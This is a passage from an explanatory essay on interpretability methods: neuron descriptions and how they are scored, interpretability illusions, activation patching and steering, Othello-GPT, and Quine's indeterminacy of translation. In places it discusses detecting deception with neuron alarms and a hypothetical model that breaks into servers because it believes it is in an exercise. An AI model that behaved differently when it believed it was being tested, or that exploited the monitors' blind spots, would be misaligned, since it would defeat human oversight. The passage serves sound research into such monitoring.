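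They had also considered whether cats and cars might share some feature. They generated pictures to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and saw in them a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They concluded that the neuron was detecting all of these rather than some subtle shared property.

Superposition could explain why a network would do this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that store five concepts between them. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", and A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple". Anyone who described neuron A without looking at B would have to mention both dogs and apples, and would not find anything they share.

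On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew the 2020 reading in an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he recalls opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, asking for the first time what single thing the neuron might represent, and deciding that it was a V-shape neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

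A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics reports that the neuron is also active on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames activate it too. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. We can compare these cases with what each description would lead us to expect.

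| Image | Active? | Expected if "cats and cars" | Expected if "V-shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Front of a car, at an angle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Corner of a pool table | Yes | No | Yes |
| V-shaped flames | Yes | No | Yes |
| Snail's shell | No | No | No |
| Dobermann's face | No | No | Perhaps |

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence for the new reading. The bullet train is weaker evidence, because its nose is a shiny vehicle front and someone who accepted the car-detector reading might have expected it to work. The snail's shell fits both descriptions, so it favours neither.

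The dobermann is harder to classify. The American Kennel Club's breed standard says the head should resemble a blunt wedge from the front and the side, and a wedge is close to a V. If we count the dobermann as V-shaped, it is an exception to the new description, but if we decide it is too blunt, it supports the description. The activation is the same either way, so a researcher who looked it up before classifying dobermanns would be tempted to choose the classification that suited them.

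The cats' legs also need an explanation. If V-shapes fully explain the neuron's activity, it should be more active when two legs meet in a V than when they hang straight down side by side.

Cammarata has since qualified the re-reading. Head Topics reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V-shape as their common feature. This claim is weaker and less risky than "it's not a cat and car neuron". If the neuron is active on a V-shaped cat partly because it is a cat, the 2020 description was partly right.

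### Could a broad enough description fit anything?

Any collection of things has something in common if we can choose how general to be. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, unintentionally gives an example. It describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on seemingly unrelated things that are all manufactured in Italy: red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, parts for racing bicycles, warships, machines for wrapping cigarettes, and insulin.

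But Italy also makes spectacles, espresso machines and pasta, and a neuron that tracked Italian products should be active on those too. If it isn't, "made in Italy" fits the eight items but doesn't describe what the neuron responds to. The description is easy to test and quite likely to fail, because most of what it covers lies outside the list that suggested it.

Scoring does guard against the broadest descriptions, if some of the texts have low activations. In the courtroom example, a judge given the description "texts about things" would predict 10 for every text. Because the predictions would never vary, the formula's denominator would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. The danger comes from descriptions of medium breadth, which a describer can widen to cover the known cases and narrow to avoid the known exceptions, as in "V-shapes, but not blunt ones".

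The remedy is to fix the predictions before looking at the activations. Suppose Cammarata picked ten new images, five with a sharp V and five without, wrote down which were which, and only then ran the network. If the neuron's activations had nothing to do with V-shapes, the chance that the five V-shaped images would have the five highest activations is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five images out of ten. With ten images of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756. The pool table and the flames would be strong evidence if he had named them in advance, but they are weaker evidence if he found them by browsing images already known to activate the neuron, since a describer tries to make the description fit those images.

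This test would rule out luck, but not every rival description. The new images should also separate the two readings, which means including cats without V-shapes and V-shapes without cats. Imagine average activations like these:

| | With a V-shape | Without a V-shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 5 |
| Neither cat nor car | 4 | 0 |

A judge who predicted 10 for every V-shape and 0 for everything else would get a correlation of 0.62 over these four averages, and one who did the same for cats would get 0.78. The best simple description would be "cats and V-shapes, and most of all V-shaped cats". A judge who used it to predict 10 for V-shaped cats, 5 for other cats and other V-shapes, and 0 for everything else would get 0.99. People could agree on these invented numbers and on the best description, and still disagree about whether the neuron has one function or two.

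Cammarata thinks neurons of this sort show *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds related ones. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where the "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Each step is easy to follow, but people can connect most pairs of ideas if they are allowed enough steps. Recursive generalization also predicts the order in which the responses appear, so researchers could test it by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether "iy" really came before "do it yourself".

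Another of his examples is more convincing. He found a neuron in a large language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on some web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns text into a seemingly random string of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and when he translated the Bengali, it fitted too.

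Base64 text has only one correct decoding, so the describer couldn't choose one that fit his description. Translation gives him some choice, because the same Bengali word could mean "price" or "cost", and only "price" begins with "pr". To remove that choice, he could ask a translator who didn't know about the neuron.

### Ninety per cent and 1.7 per cent

The essay's largest claims concern language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% have no known explanation. Head Topics notes that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. IBTimes UK says that he calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

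Many readers compared the 90% with the results of OpenAI's 2023 project, where the corresponding figure seemed to be 1.7%. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, which is 1.7% of the model's 307,200. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so half the variance corresponds to a score of about 0.7.

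The older percentage therefore counts descriptions that passed a numerical test, while the newer one counts neurons that seemed to an auditor to have one main job. Description B, "prison sentences", would pass the old test with its score of 0.73, although it misses one of the two texts that matter most. A neuron with one clear job might still fail the old test, because GPT-4 described it badly or because its weaker activations follow no obvious pattern.

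The older number also depended heavily on the choice of texts. Bills and colleagues got it by scoring on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. When they used only random excerpts, the number of neurons that passed fell from 5,203 to 732.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi agrees. Cammarata has made a closer one. Hindustan Times reports that he went back to the same model, GPT-2 XL, with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. A sample that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference from 1.7%. But the describers were better in 2026 and the standard was different, and we can't tell how much of the change comes from each. Someone could find out by scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons exactly as in 2023.

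Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has been more doubtful. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Nanda and Cammarata disagree about where to draw the line between one meaning and several, so they can look at the same activations for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" and count differently.

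They could settle it for practical purposes by saying why they are counting meanings. If engineers want to know when a neuron will be active, the full list of cases matters more than whether we call them one meaning. Cammarata seems to accept something like this. He would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because they are probably similar within the network.

Nanda's other objection is that correct descriptions of single neurons might not be enough. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both descriptions could be accurate and score very well without revealing what the network does with the combination. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks it is easier to understand a whole network, where each explanation constrains its neighbours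 like entries in a crossword, than to find a vague concept such as "deception" among unexplained neurons.

The essay also doesn't settle whether superposition exists, although it began with a case that many people took as proof of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned against equating superposition with mixed neurons, which activate on unrelated things, because a network with enough neurons for every concept may still spread each concept over several of them. So a mixed neuron is weak evidence for superposition, and finding that a neuron has a single function is only weak evidence against superposition elsewhere.

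Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means that nobody has found a good explanation yet. That seems right, since the 2020 researchers could report only that they had looked for a common feature and not found one. But his own finding is then partly a claim about the observer too. He has found a description, and he still has to show that it tells us about the neuron and not just about his ingenuity. The predictions on new images would show this. His satisfaction on seeing the pattern is not enough, since the 2020 researchers were also satisfied with their description.

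### High scores that mislead

New inputs are a good test only if they differ enough from the old ones, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an earlier language model that many researchers used at the time, using sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, a set of questions paired with possible answers, Wikipedia, and a large collection of books. For each neuron they examined, they looked separately at the sentences from each source that activated it most.

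A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection often had a different theme, or none that the researchers could see. The same was true of combinations of neurons. Someone using only Wikipedia and someone using only the books would have written confident but different descriptions of the same neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron is active on a complicated mixture of things, and the sentences closest to this mixture happen to be about battles in an encyclopedia but about people apologising in novels. A describer shown the top ten encyclopedia sentences would write "battles". That regularity claim would be true of encyclopedias but not of English in general. Holding back some of the encyclopedia for scoring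 wouldn't expose the mistake, because the other sentences in it that strongly activate the neuron would also be about battles.

The way Bills and colleagues chose excerpts can also give a high score to a description that is too broad. Suppose a describer sees excerpts about Toronto and writes "Canadian cities", when the neuron is active only on Toronto. The judge will correctly predict high values for the strongly activating excerpts used for scoring, because they are also about Toronto, and low values for the random excerpts, because they seldom mention any Canadian city. The description gets an excellent score even though it has hardly been tested on other Canadian cities, such as Calgary.

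In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that express the concept and only on those. The claim is wrong about a text if the neuron is inactive when the text fits the description or active when it doesn't. They found high error rates even for the descriptions that GPT-4 scored highest. They also changed the neurons' activations and found that the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts in their descriptions.

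The "all and only" standard is the relevant one for people who plan to use a neuron as an alarm for dangerous behaviour, because they need to know when it fails to fire. It is also fairer to the description, because it tests what the description means instead of what it happened to be paired with. The standard can seem severe for a phrase of a few words, since someone who says that a colleague works on Canadian cities doesn't mean that she works on every one.

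In work revised in January 2026, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. They then had a language model describe the resulting features and score the descriptions. The same procedure gave similar scores for trained models, across different model sizes and layers.

This can happen because the texts have plenty of structure before any network processes them. A random layer multiplies the numbers for the word "dollars" by the same random weights every time, so "dollars" always leaves a similar trace. A sparse autoencoder can pick out this trace, a describer can label it "the word 'dollars'", and a judge can correctly predict where it will appear. But the random network doesn't use the trace for anything worth calling a task, and no training gave the trace a function. On accounts of representation that require use or a function, the meaning claim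 is therefore false even though the regularity claim is true.

The researchers say that some features of trained models clearly come from what the model learned, but that the usual average scores often can't show which. They recommend running the same procedure on a suitable random network and comparing the scores. If descriptions average 0.8 for the trained network and 0.75 for the random one, the 0.8 mostly reflects the texts. Features for more complicated properties, such as sarcasm, should be harder to get from random weights, so a high score for one of those would be more informative.

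### The judge's reading of the words

Using a language model as judge is convenient because everyone who runs it in the same way gets the same verdicts. The score is still less objective than the activations, because it depends on which texts the model classifies as fitting the description. Different models can classify the same text differently, just as researchers disagree about whether a fictional lie counts as deception.

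Suppose a neuron has been labelled "deception", and researchers score the label on four texts.

| Text | Activation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller tricks a pensioner into paying a false bill | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| In a novel, a courtier lies to the king | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| A seller doesn't mention the rust under the car | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Rain is expected by the evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judge 1 thinks that a lie in a novel deceives nobody but that hiding the rust deceives the buyer. Judge 2 looks for lies, whether or not anyone is taken in. Both are legitimate readings of the same one-word description. The activations are also the same, yet the correlation is 0.14 for Judge 1 and 0.99 for Judge 2.

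The score shows only that the neuron's activations follow Judge 2's use of the word "deception", not that Judge 2 is right about what deception is. Researchers can make the result more useful by writing that use into the description, for instance "somebody states a falsehood, in fiction or in fact". Judge 1 would then probably make the same predictions as Judge 2, so the score would depend little on the choice of judge. A company that wanted to catch its model hiding inconvenient facts would also learn from the longer description that this neuron is of little use to it, which was not clear from the word "deception".

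Rewriting a description can't always remove the disagreement. One of the neurons Cammarata mentions tracks the righteous feeling of a person whose cheap purchase has outperformed a more expensive one. He says neurons for feelings or social cues like this are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. If a customer writes that her cheap kettle has outlasted her sister's expensive one, a judge has to decide whether she feels righteous, amused or just pleased, and a longer description would only add more words that need the same kind of judgment. There may also be patterns that no phrase describes. Barez and colleagues say there may be concepts that matter to a model's computation but don't map neatly onto human categories, and that researchers have hardly explored them. A describer who has to answer in English will give such a pattern the closest available name, and the score will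 measure how well that name fits on the texts somebody chose.

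## Changing the internals and observing the output

Researchers don't need a judge to interpret a description if they change an activation and record what happens to the network's output. They can also learn whether the network uses a feature, which is one of Harding's criteria for representation.

### Removal, replacement and steering

Researchers can *remove* an internal value by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, *replace* it with its value on another input (activation patching), or *steer* the network by adding a fixed amount to the value.

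*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching using a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save one component's activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

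In an invented version, the model can answer only "Paris" or "Rome". Its preference for "Paris", *s*, is the value of one direction plus the contribution of the rest of the model. The probability that it answers "Paris" is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

| Run | Direction | Everything else | *s* | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, unchanged | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Eiffel Tower, direction set to zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
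| Colosseum, unchanged | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Colosseum, value copied from Eiffel Tower | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Colosseum, steered by adding 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The effect of removing the direction depends on what researchers replace its value with. Setting the value to zero lowers the probability of "Paris" from 97% to 62%. Setting it to 1, its average over the two unchanged sentences, lowers the probability only to 82%. Both figures are exact, but a paper that reports only that "removing the direction made 'Paris' less likely" leaves out a choice that more than doubled the effect.

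### The case for interventions

Taylor argues that an interpreter can answer a stubborn interlocutor only with more readings. An interpretability researcher seems to have a better answer, because she can write down a prediction for the output, change the activation, and show the interlocutor the result. In the invented example, the probability of "Paris" after patching is 92% whether the interlocutor thinks the direction stands for Paris, France, or nothing.

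The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument in 1983 for the existence of electrons. Physicists had changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and Hacking concluded that if people can spray something, it is real. He allowed that physicists' theories about electrons might still be wrong.

A successful patch likewise gives good evidence that changing the direction affects the output, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. The value copied from the Eiffel Tower sentence might represent the city or the landmark. The researcher could patch it into "The Colosseum was built by". If the model answers "Gustave Eiffel", the value probably represents the landmark, and if it still answers "the Romans", the value may represent only the city. She has to think of both descriptions before she can design this test, but she can read the model's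 answer without anyone interpreting the direction.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

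Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about the rules or even that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had just memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy only on games that didn't start with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

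Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with roughly a quarter when applied to an untrained network. So the trained network's activations contained much more information about the board than the untrained network's, but this didn't show that the trained network used that information to choose moves.

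#### Editing the board

Li and colleagues picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. Editing one layer was often not enough. In one case they describe, the next layer restored the original disc because it still had access to unedited information from earlier in the game. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer.

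The rules determine which moves are legal after an edit of this kind. Suppose part of a row reads black, white, white, empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square and trap both white discs. If the edit changes the white disc next to the empty square to black, the same move no longer traps anything in that row, so the network should stop predicting it unless it traps discs in another direction.

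Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited network listed about six illegal moves per hundred positions.

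Another 1,000 edits produced boards that legal play could never reach. For these, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen these positions in training, so it could not have memorised the moves that went with them.

This is about as good as a check on a network's internals gets. A short program can decide which moves are legal, and nobody who knows the rules will dispute its answer. Li and colleagues also trained the probes on the contents of squares, not on legal moves, so the training did not guarantee that the network's new predictions would be right. Anyone who denies that the activations encode the board state has to explain why edits designed to change one square also changed the predicted moves on other squares as the rules require.

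### "Black" or "mine"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear, because linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by its colour. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for "black" and "white".

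A little algebra shows why. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe given *m* and *t* computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, which must be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

- A black disc gives *a* + *b* + *c* on black's turn and −*a* − *b* + *c* on white's. These add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive.
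- A white disc gives −*a* + *b* + *c* on black's turn and *a* − *b* + *c* on white's. These also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative.

No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe for "mine" only has to read off *m*.

Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention modules that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's. They could edit the model's representation of the board just by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. When they flipped discs, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased discs, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

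#### How much the vocabulary matters

Li and colleagues' edits had worked nearly as well, although they used the less suitable labels. On any one turn, both sets of labels describe the same edit. If it is black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". So a successful edit on one turn couldn't show which labels were better.

An experimenter can test whether a direction stands for "mine" or "black" by pushing the activations the same way along it on both players' turns. If it stands for "mine", the square should become black on black's turn and white on white's, but if it stands for "black", the square should become black on both. The network's predicted moves would show which had happened, so the choice between the two labels isn't a matter of taste.

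Nanda and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to settle, a hypothetical physics model with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. Either quantity determines the other, so no intervention on the neuron could favour one description. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

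They also warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In Othello, doing so made the representation seem more complicated than it was. The same mistake could hide a simple representation of deception if the model groups cases differently than the researchers' labels do.

#### Later work on Othello

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) uses the same "mine" and "yours" labels and reports that linear probe accuracy rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in the last few. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" (matching activations to the board without labelled examples) and found that the models had learned very similar board features. These findings make it unlikely that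 the original result was an accident of one network.

But the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, contrary to what Nanda and colleagues expected. They suggest that the network may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still worked in this phase, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. So the board affects the predictions even when the network may also have another way to make them.

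### Effects through an unused pathway

An edit to the Othello network has to change a whole set of predicted moves correctly. An intervention that only has to produce a single answer can more easily do so through the wrong mechanism. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work out by hand.

The network receives a number *x* and computes three activations, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, whose weight is 0. Changing *h*₂ would change the output, but *h*₂ is 0 on every input, so only *h*₃ carries *x* from input to output.

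Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5. If they patch *h*₃, the output becomes 5, as expected. But they get the same output if they instead patch a direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The value along this direction is (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2, which is 1/√2 on the input 1 and 5/√2 on the input 5. To raise it by the difference without changing the value along any perpendicular direction, they add 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

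The patch used the difference in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂, a pathway that is dormant whenever the network runs normally. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the network passes its number through *h*₁ and *h*₂.

#### A case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model uses the order of the names to avoid repeating "John". They searched for directions that carried this order and measured how much patching each one reduced the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

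| What they patched | One layer's neurons | The running total after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The running total is the list of numbers that every layer adds to. The disconnected part of the neuron direction is the part that doesn't affect the layer's output. The disconnected part of the running-total direction is the part that doesn't affect certain components of three attention modules, which earlier work had linked to the task. The running-total direction still works when its disconnected part is removed, but the neuron direction loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues call the neuron result an *interpretability illusion*. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random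 numbers, so this kind of effect needn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions, and they use the small network to show this. Its output responds only to changes along the line (0, 2, 1). The part of the *h*₃ direction that lies along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with that part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test makes the *h*₃ direction appear to be an illusion even though it really carries the number.

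This result depends on the patching method. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line through the remaining part, which means first scaling that part up to length 1. The activations then change from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The arithmetic doesn't support Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. Still, the rescaled test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, because the suspicious combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂ leaves a part along the same line, so it also passes.

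In GPT-2, the 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the measure can fall by about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider a reduction of this size significant for one component, because a few such components acting together could change the answer.

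Part of the dispute is about what counts as the network's normal pathway. Anyone can check that *h*₂ is zero on every ordinary input. But Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network can also be described in rotated coordinates, in which the suspicious direction plays the role of *h*₃. They therefore rely on the boundaries between a real model's components, arguing that attention modules and neuron blocks do different jobs. Wu and colleagues think the supposed illusions reflect how networks represent information across many neurons.

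Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory requires a true one to compare it with, which is hard to define. Their best evidence comes from the random weights, because if an untrained layer can produce the same effect, a researcher has little reason to think the trained layer carries the order of the names. They recommend searching in the running total and checking a direction's role in other ways. This is compatible with the advice of Wu and colleagues, who recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on different ones.

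### What a successful intervention supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to assess what such evidence can support. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | The model represents refusal at this layer |
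| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a request that it answered | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other requests |

A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to alter the output, but not that the network needs that component. Another component might do the same job, and different explanations can pass the same causal tests. Removing a component can also mislead researchers, because some language models have backup components that become active when the usual ones are removed. A researcher who saw no change in the output might then wrongly conclude that the removed component did nothing.

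Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what would have happened on a particular run are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about claims that concern a change to a single activation, because researchers can make that change and rerun the network on the same prompt. They have to specify what they put in the activation's place and which other values they held fixed. It is much harder to test a claim about what a model would have done "if it had not wanted to deceive the user", because someone first has to decide which change to the activations that phrase describes.

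Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. To count these, they had to decide what researchers meant by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventions in the field, so the count is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

### Steering towards honesty

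Researchers can control a model's behaviour by steering it, but Joshi and colleagues argue that more evidence is needed to show that the model represents the concept the researchers have in mind. Suppose researchers add a direction they call "honesty" while a model writes advertisements for a car with a rusty floor, and the share that mention rust rises from 8% to 71%. Anyone can repeat the experiment and count the advertisements that mention rust, which settles whether adding the direction has this effect on this prompt.

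The result fits both "honesty" and "finding fault". The researchers can test which description is better by asking for an advertisement for a car in perfect condition. If the steered model mentions a dent, the direction isn't simply making it more honest, and people who had preferred either description should agree. If it mentions no defects, that is some evidence for "honesty", since the test could have counted against it.

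The rules of Othello determine whether a move is legal, but other outputs need a judge, as the label "deception" did. If someone asks the steered model whether his poem is any good and it replies that it enjoyed the second verse, one judge may call this honest and another evasive.

The investigators of the server break-in could use the same approach. Suppose they find a direction that seems to stand for "this is an exercise", remove it, and the break-ins stop. Removing the direction changed the behaviour, but it might only have made the model more cautious in general. To check, they could run the model on a real server whose owner has given it permission to break in. A generally more cautious model should hold back there too, but one that has only lost the assumption that the server is part of an exercise should still break in.

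## When several explanations fit the same network

The server with permission would be a useful test because the two accounts of the removed direction predict different behaviour there. But two explanations may predict the same result for every test anyone has run, and perhaps for every test anyone could run. W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translators face this problem.

### Gavagai

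Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". He points at more rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker agrees each time. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speaker would agree in the same situations if the word meant either of these.

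The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", because an ear and a foot are different parts. But the question uses the local word he translates as "same". A second linguist could translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and then "yes" would fit "rabbit part" equally well.

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that combinations of words reveal more. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should be willing to say "white gavagai" about a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they say it only about white rabbits, "rabbit" looks like the better translation. The second linguist can still translate "white" as "part of a white animal", but his dictionary gets clumsier with each such change.

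Scientists often have evidence that fits several incompatible theories, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. Physicists in this position usually assume that at most one of the theories is true, even if nobody ever finds out which. Quine's *indeterminacy of translation* is the stronger claim that two translation manuals could disagree with each other and still both fit every truth about nature, including everything about the speaker's brain. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right. Noam Chomsky objected that linguists face only underdetermination, as physicists do, and should likewise accept their best theory as true.

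The rabbit example supports Quine's claim only for single words. "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit part" are true in the same situations, so the two manuals differ only in the reference they assign to the word. Quine also made the more controversial claim that translations of whole sentences could conflict.

Interpretability researchers come close to the complete knowledge that Quine could only imagine. If two explanations of a network still fit, the researchers may need a cleverer experiment, or there may be no further fact about the network that would help them choose between the two.

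### Identifiability

Statisticians have a more practical version of this problem. A quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would always produce different data. Suppose a shop weighs its boxes only with their lids on. A total of 900 grams could be an 800-gram box with a 100-gram lid or a 700-gram box with a 200-gram lid. The shop can find out which by weighing one lid, but not by weighing more closed boxes of the same kind.

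Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' criteria for a valid explanation. So whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which explanations researchers allow and which tests they use, as well as on the network. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which people can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

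### A network with two readings

We can work through a small network by hand. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1, and computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says the network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. On this reading, *h*₁ counts how many inputs are on, and *h*₂ means "both". When both are on, the network subtracts 2 to bring the answer back to 0.

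Another researcher says the network does binary addition, in which 1 + 1 is written 10. On this reading, *h*₁ is the total, *h*₂ is the carry, and the output is the digit that stays in the column. The network subtracts 2 because carrying moves two units into the next column.

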